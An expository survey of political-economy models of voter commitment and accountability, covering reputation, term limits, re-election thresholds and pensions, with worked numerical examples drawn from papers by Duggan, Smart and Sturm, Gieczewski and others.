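The incumbent party's best choice is to borrow *b* = (1 − *P*²)/(1 + *P*²), where *P* is its chance of re-election. If it is certain to be re-elected, it borrows nothing. With an even chance, it borrows 0.6, so it spends 1.6 and leaves 0.4 for the next term. Half the time, the other party governs next and has only that 0.4 to spend. In Alesina and Tabellini's fuller model, debt also rises as re-election becomes less likely.

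Parties may instead disagree about how much to spend. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that knows a bigger spender will replace it. If the conservatives are stubborn enough, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power, and the debt limits what their successor spends. Alesina and Tabellini quote a 1987 remark in the *New York Times* that Ronald Reagan secretly loved his deficit because it discouraged spending on social welfare.

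The government here fears that the next majority will want something else, whatever voters learn about the government itself. A binding promise of re-election would remove its reason to borrow, but would also keep it in office when the next majority wanted the other party. In the simplified version, there is an even chance that the next majority will favour the other purpose. With free elections, each majority gets what it wants, and their payoffs add up to √1.6 + √0.4 = 1.90. With guaranteed re-election there is no debt, but half the time the second majority gets nothing it values, so the expected total is only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The gain of about 0.10 from preventing the debt is smaller than the loss of 0.50 from preventing a change of party.

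Incumbents can also do the opposite and leave future policy open so that voters will still need someone like them. In *Time-Inconsistent Candidates vs. Time-Inconsistent Voters* (Pani and Perroni, 1999), governments decide on two issues. One affects foreign investors, who need to know that the next government won't change course. If the incumbent settles that issue in advance, voters can choose his successor for her views on the other. If he leaves it open, they may prefer a candidate who resembles him on both. Pani and Perroni point out that Britain's Conservatives never made the Bank of England independent during their 18 years in power, while the next Labour government did so promptly.

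Pani and Perroni also consider giving one government both terms, which has the same effect as a promise of re-election that voters can't break. The incumbent then has no reason to leave the first issue open, but a majority may still prefer to hold the second election. Voters can then elect one candidate to settle the first issue and another to decide the second, which can give them a combination of policies that no single candidate would choose.

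## Whether reputation can make the promise credible

Incumbents take these precautions because they expect the voter to do whatever suits her on election day. But if elections continue, later incumbents can see how she treated earlier ones, so breaking a promise may do her more harm than good.

### Weighing the gain against lost trust

Suppose that breaking a promise gains someone *g* once, and that other people's distrust then costs her *L* in every later period. If each period counts δ times as much as the one before, the promise holds when

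*g* ≤ δ*L* + δ²*L* + δ³*L* + …,

with one term on the right for each period that the distrust lasts. If it lasts for ever, the right-hand side is δ*L*/(1 − δ).

In the inflation example with *a* = *b* = 1, a policymaker with discretion chooses inflation of 1. Suppose he promises a lower rate, π\*, and people believe him. Choosing 1 anyway reduces his loss this year by ½(1 − π\*)². Barro and Gordon assume that people then distrust him for one period. They expect inflation of 1, he delivers it, and his loss is ½ when it could have been ½π\*². He therefore keeps his promise if

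(1 − π\*)² ≤ δ(1 − π\*²), which means π\* ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

For other values of *a* and *b*, the lowest rate he can credibly promise is the same fraction of the discretionary rate. That fraction is about 5 per cent if δ is 0.9 and a third if δ is 0.5. He can't credibly promise zero, because he would gain 0.5 now by cheating and lose 0.5 a year later, when it counts for less. If people distrusted him for two years, he could credibly promise zero as long as δ was at least 0.62. If they distrusted him for ever, δ would only need to be at least 0.5. The model doesn't determine how long the distrust lasts.

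The same test applies to the voter in the accounts example if a new incumbent arrives every two terms. She gains 1 by dismissing a bad incumbent who has opened the books. If later incumbents then stop believing her, she averages 3 per two-term cycle instead of 4. She therefore keeps her promise if 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least ½ per cycle. With four-year terms, that means a discount rate of at most about 9 per cent a year. Distrust must also last longer than one cycle, because otherwise she would lose only δ, which is less than the 1 she gains.

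| What the voter promises to incumbents who open the books | Share of incumbents who are bad | Gain from breaking the promise | Loss in each later cycle | Lowest δ per cycle | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-election for all | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 9% |
| Re-election for good ones, and a one in five chance for bad ones | 50% | 1 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 12% |
| Re-election for all | 10% | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.8% |

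The lottery is easier to sustain because it is worth more to the voter, though later incumbents must be able to see that she followed its result. The promise is much harder to keep when bad incumbents are rare. A challenger is then probably good, so the voter gains more by dismissing a bad incumbent, and she will seldom need another bad one to trust her.

In a 2007 model by Enriqueta Aragonès, Thomas Palfrey and Andrew Postlewaite, voters believe a candidate's campaign promises only if he has never broken one, so a patient candidate keeps promises that he would otherwise drop once in office.

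### A voter who might always keep her word

The test above works only if nobody knows which cycle will be the last. Otherwise the promise loses its credibility in that cycle and then in each earlier one, just as voters lose control in Barro's model when politicians have a last term.

Another kind of reputation can work even when everyone knows when the interaction will end. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson studied a business that faces a series of possible rivals. The owner would rather share the market than start a price war, but he may fight the first few rivals so that later ones think he enjoys fighting. David Backus and John Driffill applied the idea to inflation in 1985. If the public thinks a policymaker may be the kind who always keeps inflation low, a policymaker who is tempted to raise it has a reason to keep it low too.

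In the accounts example, suppose incumbents think the voter may be someone who always keeps her word. In the last cycle, an ordinary voter will dismiss a bad incumbent who has opened the books. A bad incumbent who opens them gives up 1 for a chance of winning 5, so he does so only if he thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the voter always keeps her word.

One cycle earlier, an ordinary voter loses 1 by keeping her word. If doing so makes the next bad incumbent trust her, she can expect 4.5 in the last cycle instead of 3. The extra 1.5 makes up for the loss if δ is at least two thirds. She therefore has a reason to keep her promise at least some of the time, which makes incumbents more willing to believe it.

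A bad incumbent will open the books only if he thinks there is a high enough chance that the voter always keeps her word. Working backwards from the last cycle shows that the chance needed falls by a factor of five for each extra cycle, to 1 in 25 with two cycles left and 1 in 125 with three. If incumbents initially put this chance at 1 in 100, even an ordinary voter will always keep her word while at least four cycles remain. After that she occasionally breaks it, and in the last cycle she always does.

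But her reputation has to be good enough at the start. If incumbents put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and only three cycles remain, every bad incumbent keeps the books shut, and she never gets to show that she would re-elect one who opened them. The business owner in Kreps and Wilson's model does not have this problem, because rivals who doubt him enter the market and give him a chance to fight.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalized the theory in 1989 by finding how much a patient player can secure through reputation against a series of short-lived opponents. Kartik and colleagues also cite a later result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. It shows that if opponents see only noisy signs of a patient player's actions, they eventually learn her type, and an ordinary player loses her false reputation.

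### Can an electorate have a reputation?

A single voter can weigh the gain from breaking the promise today against later distrust, but an electorate has millions of members, and they change. Suppose 2 per cent of voters leave the electorate each year through death or emigration, and that voters care only about elections held before they leave. About 85 per cent remain after an eight-year cycle. If each voter would otherwise use a δ of 0.8 per cycle, the effective δ is 0.68. This is enough to sustain the promise in the first row of the table above, but not the one in the last row.

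Changing membership also weakens the second kind of reputation. If the last electorate re-elected a bad incumbent because its members valued keeping their word, the next electorate's members may not. But changing membership could help a reputation last. In some models that Kartik and colleagues cite, a player's type can change over time, so others never become certain of it and she has to keep proving herself.

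Ballots are secret, so politicians can't single out the voters who broke a promise. In *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Elections with Adverse Selection*, Duggan (2013) assumes that people respond only to past policies and to who won, not to how any individual voted. Even under this assumption, future politicians can punish the electorate collectively by behaving worse towards everybody after it dismisses someone it should have kept. To do so, they must be able to tell that the electorate broke a promise. If it dismissed an incumbent during a recession, later incumbents may not know whether it would also have done so in normal times.

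The effect of having only one vote among millions depends on how people think about voting. Suppose a voter has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. This divides both her expected gain from breaking the promise and her expected loss from future distrust by a million. If she votes as though her ballot will decide the result, and counts the later consequences, she makes the same decision as she would if she were the only voter.

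Kartik and colleagues doubt that a mass electorate can coordinate on a complicated plan for the future, so they assume that each person votes for whoever will serve her best in the coming term. Such voters break any promise if doing so makes them better off in that term.

But a voter who knows that her ballot will almost certainly change nothing also has little to gain from breaking a promise. A slight wish to be fair or a slight dislike of the incumbent could decide whether she keeps it. This makes it harder to predict whether voters will keep their promises, but it doesn't mean that they will break them.

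### Rewarding a whole record

Ramos, Avidit Acharya and Elliot Lipnowski study what a single voter could achieve if she remembered an incumbent's whole record. As in Ferejohn's model, all politicians have the same abilities, and the voter can't tell bad luck from idleness.

Suppose there is a one in four chance each term that circumstances allow the incumbent to achieve something. If they do, his result equals his effort, which can be anything from 0 to 1; otherwise it is 0. A term in office is worth 1 to him, full effort reduces his payoff by 0.96, and the next term counts 0.6 times as much as this one.

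If the voter applies the same standard every term and dismisses anyone who misses it, the most effort she can get is 0.625. At that standard, the work needed to win another term costs the incumbent as much as re-election is worth to him. Each new term is therefore worth only 1 to him, the same as if he did no work and left at the end of it. Seen from the term before, a new term is worth 0.6, which is exactly what an effort of 0.625 costs him.

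She can get more by making success lead to greater security. The best arrangement for her has three stages:

- A newcomer must make a full effort if circumstances allow, and he loses office if he fails.
- After one success, the voter asks for an effort of 0.94. If he fails, he stays in office but has to start again on a newcomer's terms.
- After two successes in a row, he keeps office for ever and does nothing.

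The second stage is worth 1.6 to the incumbent, because he could idle for one term and still begin the next as a newcomer. Discounted back one term, it is worth 0.96, which exactly equals the disutility of full effort. Permanent security is worth 2.5, enough to make him work in the second stage.

In the paper's own numerical example, politicians are more patient and circumstances are favourable four times out of five. By the paper's formulas, a politician needs eight successes in a row before he can fail without risking his job, and 18 in a row to become permanently safe. He can recover from an occasional failure along the way. Ramos and his co-authors prove that whenever the voter can't get everything she wants from a constant standard, her best arrangement eventually makes some incumbent permanently safe.

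In Ferejohn's model, the voter gains nothing by replacing one politician with another. Here politicians are still identical, but the voter gains from a replacement because she has promised to re-elect an incumbent who has stopped working and has promised a newcomer nothing. Her promise is credible only because of what would happen if she broke it. In the equilibrium that Ramos and his co-authors suggest, every later politician would do nothing, and she would replace each of them after one term. A newcomer would then be worth no more to her than the incumbent.

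Attractive jobs outside politics can help the voter. If a secure incumbent leaves for one, the voter has rewarded him without having to keep him in office, and she can start again with someone she owes nothing. But politicians who expect to leave soon care less about future terms, so promises of security motivate them less.

Re-election rates fit the model in some respects. In American House elections from 1946 to 1984, members seeking a second term were the most likely to lose, and rates in Norway and Britain followed a similar pattern. Ramos and his co-authors acknowledge that experience, seniority and loyal local support could also explain this. They conclude that a very safe seat doesn't prove voters have lost control, since voters may have promised the politician that security as a reward.

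### Would voters abandon the punishment?

Once a politician is permanently safe, the voter can expect nothing from him. She might propose that everyone forget the old promise and start again. If she dismissed him, she might also ask later politicians to forget that she broke her promise. They would have a reason to agree, because they would otherwise lose office after one term.

An equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if people wouldn't abandon it in this way. Ramos and his co-authors adapt a version of this test from David Pearce. The voter can abandon a bad outcome only for a better one that she wouldn't later want to abandon for the same reason. The test therefore selects the equilibrium in which her prospects at their worst point are as good as possible. If her prospects in another equilibrium never fell that low, she would switch to it.

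In the example, permanent security fails the test. The arrangement that passes keeps the first stage but makes the second less demanding. After one success, the voter asks for an effort of only 0.375. If the incumbent succeeds again, he is re-elected on the same easy terms. If he fails, he stays in office but goes back to a newcomer's terms, so he always has a reason to put in some effort.

| Arrangement | Newcomer's effort | Effort after one success | Effort after two successes in a row | Voter's average per term, starting with a newcomer | Her average from the worst point onwards |
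|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard every term | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Permanent security | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.236 | 0 |
| Limited security | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.227 | 0.164 |

These averages follow from the paper's formulas and give later terms less weight. If effort were visible, the voter could get at most 0.25. Limited security gives her nearly as much as permanent security, and even at its worst point she is better off than with a constant standard. Ramos and his co-authors show that such arrangements exist whenever δ is greater than 1/(2 − μ) but less than the cost of full effort, where μ is the chance of favourable circumstances.

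A mild punishment is enough to support this arrangement. If the voter dismisses an incumbent who has earned easy terms, his successor can start on the same terms. The voter then averages 0.164 whether she keeps her promise or breaks it, so she gains nothing by breaking it. The successor has no reason to forgive her, because forgiving her would mean working harder. Because the voter is only indifferent, she might still break the promise if she had any other reason to prefer a new incumbent.

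### What happens when politicians differ

Ramos and his co-authors also add politicians who lack the skill to succeed. The voter dismisses anyone who fails in his first term. One success proves that a politician is skilled, and the voter can then reward and punish him much as before.

If skilled politicians are rare, the voter is reluctant to dismiss one. Suppose one politician in five is skilled, circumstances are favourable a quarter of the time, and success requires both. Only one newcomer in 20 succeeds, so after dismissing a skilled incumbent the voter waits 20 terms on average for another success. She may therefore promise him more security from the start, which reduces the effort she can expect from him later.

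This extension avoids the problem in the accounts example. Unskilled politicians can never do what the voter asks, so she never has to promise re-election to someone whose good conduct shows that she should replace him. She instead has trouble carrying out a threat against a good politician.

In *Making Elections Work*, Anesi and Buisseret (2022) go further and give conditions under which voters can come arbitrarily close to the first best without commitment, even though both types and conduct are hidden. Earlier work had argued that accountability is poor because voters cannot commit and can only keep or replace an incumbent. According to a University of Luxembourg news item, the paper concludes that accountability fails because of how people use elections, not because of limits in elections themselves.

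In the online appendix, Anesi and Buisseret divide time into long blocks and judge each candidate by his record over each block. If the record strays too far from what honest conduct would be expected to produce, he becomes ineligible for several later blocks. Long blocks make it easier to tell bad luck from bad conduct. If an honest politician succeeds half the time, for example, his success rate will be between 40 and 60 per cent in about two thirds of 10-term blocks, but in 96 per cent of 100-term blocks.

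The result therefore requires voters and politicians to be extremely patient. A hundred four-year terms would take 400 years, though the same method could work faster if voters could judge politicians more often. According to Kartik and colleagues, the model also assumes that each politician's type changes over time and that severe punishments support the voters' strategy. The result shows that lack of commitment doesn't always prevent a good outcome, but leaves open whether an actual electorate could keep a promise to a politician who has revealed a lasting defect.

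### Memory can support bad outcomes too

If voters and politicians can respond to the whole past, they can also enforce outcomes that almost nobody wants. Duggan considers politicians who care only about policy and whose preferences are hidden. He proves that if everyone is patient enough, almost any sequence of policies can be an equilibrium, the kind of result economists call a folk theorem. Politicians at one end of the spectrum may even keep choosing policies close to the other end, because deviating would lead to something they like less. Duggan concludes that the model loses all predictive power without some limit on how people respond to the past.

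Even models with less scope for punishment can have several equilibria. In *Accountability in Markovian elections*, Duggan and Forand (2025) assume that voters know an incumbent's preferences but that neither side can commit. There is always an equilibrium in which a politician who shares the voter's policy preferences does what the voter would have done, but there can also be bad equilibria. They identify a class of "reciprocal" equilibria in which the voter's payoff approaches the best possible as everyone becomes more patient.

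*Dynamic Elections and the Limits of Accountability* (Duggan and Forand, 2014) gives an example of a bad equilibrium called the "curse of ambition". A politician shares the voter's policy preferences but also wants to stay in office, so he chooses bad policies if they lead to re-election and good ones lead to defeat. The voter can't use her vote to get good policies while politicians expect to lose office for choosing them.

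### Should a model let voters remember?

A Markov equilibrium rules out the first kind of reputation by assumption. In the repeated accounts example, whether the voter kept her last promise doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff in the next cycle, so the next incumbent must ignore it. The voter then loses nothing by breaking her promise, and her average stays at 3.

When incumbents' types are hidden, theorists often study equilibria in which behavior depends on the past only through what voters believe about the current incumbent. *Dynamic Political Agency with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Berliant and Duggan 2008) proves that such an equilibrium exists. In it, voters can remember evidence about the incumbent's ability, but nobody can punish them for breaking a promise to his predecessor.

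The second kind of reputation could survive a similar restriction if that restriction also allowed for incumbents' beliefs about the voter. In the calculation with a known last cycle, people need to know only how many cycles remain and how likely the voter is to be someone who always keeps her word. Her past conduct matters because it changes that probability.

There are good reasons to limit memory. In *Optimal Political Career Dynamics* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos accept that a large electorate may struggle to coordinate on finely adjusted rewards. A simple rule also gives researchers a prediction to test, whereas Duggan's folk theorem allows almost anything. If small, random likes and dislikes influence voters, rules that depend on irrelevant past events may not last, as Bhaskar and colleagues found in a related class of games.

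Ramos and his co-authors reply that a voter who can't commit can still remember. She may refuse to accept a poor future, but she can still treat politicians according to their records. In their example with limited security, she would have good reason to abandon a constant standard, because the alternative gives her better prospects at every point.

It is harder to coordinate on an 18-step route to permanent security than on a promise to re-elect anyone who opens the books. But even the simpler promise is credible only if incumbents agree on what counts as breaking it and would distrust later voters if voters broke it.

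Kartik and colleagues find that even when voters care only about the coming term, steady effort and recurring shirking can both be equilibria, so that assumption doesn't always settle what will happen. For example, suppose effort reduces the value of a term in office to a politician by 30 per cent, and voters are right 80 per cent of the time about whether he worked. Both equilibria are then possible if politicians' discount factor is at least about 0.45 and the loss from replacing an incumbent is small.

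## Term limits and other rules that stand in for a promise

Voters who can't rely on reputation may still be able to write part of their decision into law. They can limit the number of terms, require incumbents to win more than half the vote, lengthen terms, or provide for politicians who lose office. Some of these rules give a bad incumbent a reason to do what voters ask, while others only make losing office matter less to him. A two-term limit can make voters want to dismiss a good incumbent who has done what they asked.

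### How a two-term limit caps effort

Duggan finds a limit on politicians' effort that holds however much they value office and however patient they are. The limit exists because an incumbent in his last term has no election ahead of him, while a newcomer does.

Suppose the accounts example repeats forever under a two-term limit. Each term is worth 2 to the voter under a good politician and 0 under a bad one, and opening the books adds 3. Nobody opens the books in his last term. If every good newcomer opened them, a newcomer's first term would be worth 5 half the time and 0 half the time, or 2.5 on average. A good incumbent's last term is worth 2, so the voter would rather have a newcomer.

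More generally, let *m* be the average value of a first term, *s* the average value of a second term, and ρ the share of newcomers who win re-election. If each term counts δ times as much as the one before, the voter's long-run average per term is

*v* = (*m* + δρ*s*) / (1 + δρ).

As in Banks and Sundaram's model with a two-term limit, the voter keeps an incumbent only if *s* is at least *v*. Since *v* is a weighted average of *m* and *s*, *m* can't be greater than *s*. No last term is worth more than 2, so first terms can't be worth more than 2 on average either. If they were, the voter would re-elect nobody, and newcomers would have no reason to open the books.

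In equilibrium, two thirds of good newcomers open the books, which makes a first term worth exactly 2 to the voter. She is then indifferent between keeping a good incumbent and electing a newcomer, and she re-elects one in five of those who opened the books. Because a second term is worth 5 to them, that chance is just enough to offset the 1 they lose by opening the books. If a second term were worth 500, she would re-elect only one in 500, and newcomers would open the books no more often.

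With δ = 0.9, the voter would average 2.34 instead of 2 if she could commit to re-electing every good incumbent who opened the books. If she could also commit to re-electing the bad ones who did, her average would rise to 2.58. In the original example only bad incumbents had reason to doubt her promise, but here good ones do too.

When results are noisy, the voter's standard is too high. Suppose politicians are equally likely to favour policy 0 or policy 1, and luck follows the same bell curve as in the earlier example based on Duggan and Martinelli's model. If a second term is worth 4 to politicians, the voter demands a result of at least 2.97 under a two-term limit, re-elects about 8 per cent of newcomers and averages 0.98 per term. Committing to a standard of 1.89 would raise her average to 1.53. Duggan likewise concludes that voters are too demanding when politicians badly want office,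 and would gain by committing to a lower cut-off.

In the earlier two-term version of that example, policy kept rising with the value of office because the game ended after the second term, so the challenger had no election ahead of him either. Smart and Sturm (2013) point out in *Term limits and electoral accountability* that this is why two-period models hide the voter's temptation to prefer a newcomer.

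### Why luck at the polls removes the cap

The cap depends on voters always choosing the candidate who will serve them better, however small the difference. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, keep the two-term limit but let random likes and dislikes also affect the vote. An incumbent then always has some chance of winning, and a better reputation improves it. If good conduct raises his chance from 20 to 25 per cent and a second term is worth 100 to him, he will give up to 5 to behave well.

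In Ferejohn's model, random likes and dislikes ruin the promise because voters have no other reason to prefer one candidate over another. In Kartik and Van Weelden's model, the incumbent's conduct still affects his chances of re-election because it affects what voters believe about his type.

The same comparison between a first and a last term now determines how often incumbents win. Suppose voters gain 1 whenever a politician handles public contracts honestly. In their last term, good politicians do so 60 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent. If office is valuable enough, almost every newcomer is honest in order to look like a good politician. Voters then learn almost nothing about which politicians are good, and an incumbent's second term is worth 0.4 on average, compared with 1 for a newcomer's first. If voters' likes and dislikes follow a standard normal distribution, only about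 27 per cent of incumbents win.

Now suppose politicians have to choose between toughness and restraint in foreign policy. Restraint is worth 0 to voters, while toughness is worth 1 in half of all crises and −2 in the rest. In their last term, good politicians are tough only when toughness is worth 1, so that term is worth 0.5 on average. Bad politicians lean towards restraint. In their last term they are tough in only 20 per cent of crises, all of them crises where toughness is worth 1, so that term is worth 0.2. Newcomers who want to look good are always tough, which is worth −0.5. Voters would rather have even a bad politician in his last term than a newcomer, and about 80 per cent of incumbents win.

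Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that this helps to explain why incumbents have an advantage in the United States and Western Europe but a smaller one, or a disadvantage, in countries such as India, Brazil and Zambia. They argue that in the second group, fear of losing office may do more to curb corruption than to distort policy. But one of the studies they cite finds neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in Brazil and India. Kartik and Van Weelden also show that the same effects appear without term limits if voters learn an incumbent's type over time, so that he has less to prove later in his career.

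### How a limit can make politicians more honest

The usual argument against term limits, as the Center for Effective Government describes it, is that they remove officials whom voters like and weaken the incentive to do a good job. Smart and Sturm argue that the prospect of re-election may instead give officials an incentive to do a bad job. In their model, as in Maskin and Tirole's, officials know better than voters whether the popular action is right. Unlike in Maskin and Tirole's, elections continue indefinitely and politicians care only about getting their way while in office.

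Suppose the popular action is right 70 per cent of the time. Good officials always want the right action. Bad officials want the popular action 30 per cent of the time, and never when the unpopular action is right. Sixty per cent of politicians are good, and each term counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

Without a term limit, an official who expects a long career won't risk it by making an unpopular choice. If politicians are patient enough, then in the best Markov equilibrium for the voter, all politicians make the popular choice in every term. Smart and Sturm describe this as a commitment problem. The voter would like to make officials less anxious to stay by announcing that she will re-elect them less often in future, but nobody would believe her.

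A two-term limit stands in for the voter's promise. A first-term official values getting his way now at 1 and one more term at no more than 0.9, so he does what he wants. The voter re-elects officials who make the popular choice, as 70 per cent of good officials and 30 per cent of bad ones do. This raises the share of good officials from 60 per cent in the first term to 78 per cent in the second.

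| Term limit | What officials do | Right decisions per term |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always make the popular choice | 0.700 |
| Three terms | Make the popular choice in the first term, then do what they want | 0.793 |
| Two terms | Do what they want in both terms | 0.863 |
| One term | Do what they want | 0.840 |

These averages follow from Smart and Sturm's assumptions and give later terms less weight. The two-term limit helps only if enough politicians are good. If one in five were good, the average under the limit would be 0.697, slightly worse than with no limit.

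A two-term limit is also worse than a one-term limit if holding office is worth more than about 0.11 per term to politicians apart from policy. First-term officials then go back to the popular choice, and the average under a two-term limit falls to 0.766. If voters always learned which action had been right, they would not need a limit, because they could get patient politicians to make the right choice every time by re-electing only those who did.

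The limit gives an official less to lose from an unpopular choice but doesn't reward that choice, since the official who makes it still loses office. Aghion and Jackson's term limit goes further by protecting a leader from removal until a fixed date.

### How a limit can weaken strong candidates

*Term Limits and Bargaining Power in Electoral Competition* (Gieczewski 2021) models elections in which voters know every candidate's ability. Before each election, the candidates commit to a policy for the coming term. A candidate may want the same policy as voters or may be biased. A biased candidate who is more able than his rival moves his policy towards what he wants until voters are almost ready to elect the rival.

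Suppose one candidate's ability is worth 0.8 per term to voters and the other's is worth 0.5. Under a one-term limit, voters lose 0.3 by choosing the weaker candidate, so the stronger one can take no more than that. Without a limit, the weaker candidate might stay for many terms. Voters could then lose as much as 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 by choosing him, and the stronger candidate can take correspondingly more.

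But a limit also makes voters discard able politicians who want what they want. Gieczewski compares rules under which an incumbent may run again with the same fixed probability after every term. A one-term limit is the best of these if politicians are biased more than half the time, and having no limit is best if they are biased less than half the time. For example, if abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each term counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, his formulas give these averages:

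| How often politicians are biased | Voters' average with a one-term limit | Voters' average with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.583 | 0.657 |
| 50% of the time | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 75% of the time | 0.417 | 0.343 |

The case for a term limit can be stronger when challengers choose whether to run, because strong incumbents scare them off and leave voters with an even worse alternative. But if running is expensive, a limit may make time in office too short to attract able candidates.

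Term limits have different effects in these models because the prospect of re-election changes politicians' behavior in different ways. In Duggan's model, politicians work because they hope to be re-elected, and they lose that incentive in their last term. In Smart and Sturm's model, the prospect of re-election makes politicians ignore what they know, so weakening it helps. Gieczewski's candidates commit to a policy before each election, so even a politician in his last term does what he promised. Voters in that model need term limits only to bargain with strong candidates, not to get effort or information.

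A term limit also rules out rewards that depend on a long record, such as the growing security in the model by Ramos and his co-authors. A two-term limit would also force voters to keep looking for new politicians in some cases that Kartik and colleagues study, where they would otherwise settle on a good one permanently.

### Who could lift a term limit

A term limit commits voters to dismissing people they may want to keep. In the example with the popular action, an official who has made the popular choice in both terms has an 89 per cent chance of being good. His third term would be worth 0.96 if he still did what he wanted, compared with an average of 0.86 under the limit. The voter and the official would both want an exception. But if newcomers expected exceptions, they would go back to making popular choices from the start.

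The limit therefore has to be harder to change than an ordinary law. Gieczewski recalls that American presidents followed an informal two-term rule until Franklin Roosevelt won four elections. Congress then passed the Twenty-second Amendment to make the rule formal. He also notes that incumbents lead many attempts to change term limits. American states began limiting their legislators' terms in 1990, and by 2003 most states with these limits had seen campaigns to repeal them, according to the Cato Institute, which supports limits.

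Gieczewski also considers letting voters decide whether an incumbent may run again. Voters remove bad incumbents and let good ones run, but when running is expensive for challengers, they bar very good incumbents because they fear nobody will oppose those incumbents later. In that case, voters sometimes enforce a term limit even though no constitution requires it.

### Requiring more than half the vote

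Requiring incumbents to win more than a simple majority commits voters to dismissing one whom a small majority wants to keep. Gersbach, in *Higher Vote Thresholds for Incumbents, Effort and Selection*, argues that this stops low-ability politicians from winning re-election by imitating abler ones, and tends to raise both average effort and the ability of those who stay. *Signalling, Incumbency Advantage, and Optimal Reelection Thresholds* similarly finds that a higher threshold makes weak politicians try less and strong ones try more. Its rough calibration suggests that a threshold of 57 per cent would maximize the average quality of members of the US Congress.

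Suppose voters in the original accounts example also like or dislike the incumbent personally, and that these feelings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About 69 per cent of them would then vote for an incumbent they knew to be good, 31 per cent for one they knew to be bad, and 50 per cent for one they knew nothing about. A re-election threshold of 57 per cent has the same effect as the tie rule in that example. If neither type opened the books, every incumbent would get 50 per cent and lose, so good ones open them.

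A bad incumbent still won't open the books, because he will lose once voters know he is bad. A threshold of 30 per cent wouldn't help either. He could then win whether or not he opened the books, so he would keep them shut. Good incumbents would do the same, and the voter's average would fall from 3 to 1. A vote threshold changes how popular an incumbent has to be, but it can't reward him for any particular act.

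Whether the re-election threshold should be raised or lowered depends on how demanding voters already are. Gersbach wants to stop voters from re-electing weak politicians too easily. In Duggan's model, voters already dismiss too many incumbents, and a higher threshold would make them dismiss even more.

Candidates can also offer their own threshold, a vote share they must reach to win re-election. VoxEU's *Vote-Share Contracts and Democracy* calls this a vote-share contract, and warns that if the threshold is too high, even incumbents of above-average ability will lose. In a model by Gersbach and Müller (2017), two candidates for an open seat make binding offers of this kind. Both offer the same threshold, which is above 50 per cent even though incumbents gain useful experience in office.

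The contract avoids one difficulty with voters' promises, because a candidate makes it and an election authority could enforce it. But if an incumbent who had promised to win 57 per cent of the vote got 53 per cent, he and most of the voters would want to ignore the contract, while the challenger would have a strong reason to go to court.

### Longer terms

Doubling the length of a term guarantees the incumbent what would have been his second term, whatever he does in the first. In the original accounts example, nobody would open the books, and the voter would again get 1 instead of 3. In Barro's model, with an interest rate of 5 per cent, lengthening terms from four years to eight raises the share of the spoils that voters have to leave the office holder from 18 to 33 per cent.

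A longer term is more useful when the fear of losing office distorts decisions, as with Maskin and Tirole's judge. It may also help when work takes time to produce results. Smart and Sturm cite a study of the Argentine Congress by Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi, who found that legislators with longer terms put in more effort. Their explanation is that legislators get recognition for their work only while they are in office.

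Constitutions can combine a long term with a ban on immediate re-election. *Reelection or term limits?* quotes Argentina's constitution of 1853, which gave the president six years and required a full term to pass before he could serve again. Voters can't undo such an arrangement at the polls unless the law lets them call an early election to remove the president. This power would protect them against a disastrous president, but it would also restore the freedom the long term was meant to take away.

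### Pensions and posts after office

Pensions and posts after office are a more direct substitute for the promise if they depend on what the incumbent did. Suppose the law gives a post to any incumbent who opens the books and then loses the election. The post is worth 1.1 to him and costs the voter 0.5. A bad incumbent now opens the books, because he gives up 1 and gets 1.1. The voter still replaces him, since the challenger is worth 1 to her and the post costs only 0.5.

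The voter gets 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5 from a bad incumbent and 5 from a good one, or 4.25 on average. If she instead kept a promise to re-elect everyone who opens the books, she would get only 4. If the post cost her more than 1, she would rather re-elect the bad incumbent than pay for it. He would still open the books, and she would get 4 without having to act against her wishes on election day.

This works because the post rewards the act that reveals his type. A pension for everyone who loses office would not work, because a bad incumbent could keep the books shut and still collect it. In Ferejohn's model, such a pension hurts voters. If it were worth half as much per term as holding office, it would halve both the effort voters could demand and what they got from that effort.

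An unconditional pension works better for the leader who divides disputed land. When he shares the voter's preferences, a pension equal to his rents from office would offset them, so weak leaders would leave voluntarily, as they do when rents are zero. At *r* = 0.35, this would raise the voter's average payoff from 0.737 to 0.799 before the cost of the pensions. About 44 per cent of leaders would collect one, so the scheme benefits her if each pension costs her less than about 0.14. Her cost could be that low because she shares the bill with millions of other taxpayers, while the leader receives the full pension.

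Pensions and posts still depend on somebody keeping a promise. If the published accounts show that the incumbent is bad, the voter would like to cancel the promised post, and public anger might encourage a legislature to do so. But a court can order a government to pay what it owes a former politician without changing the result of an election. The law also has to define the conduct it rewards, and publishing accounts is easier to define than working hard. Barro's suggestion that parties reward retiring politicians needs no legal definition, but the party then has to keep its word to someone who can do little more for it.

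## How voters behave in experiments and elections

Voters would need these legal substitutes less if they rewarded good conduct at the polls even when a challenger looked better. Fearon's argument implies that they won't. Election results alone are poor evidence of whether they do, because an incumbent who has governed well usually also looks like the better choice for the next term. In a laboratory, researchers can create cases where the incumbent has behaved well but the challenger offers higher future payoffs, or the reverse.

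### Woon's experiment

Woon (2012), in *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting*, tested whether voters try to select good politicians or to sanction bad conduct. Politicians in the experiment differ in type, which voters can't see. How well a voter does in the next term depends on whether the winner's type suits the circumstances, and she knows only how likely different circumstances are. If she looks ahead, she should judge the incumbent by what his choice reveals about his type, and consider whether he served her well only as evidence of that type.

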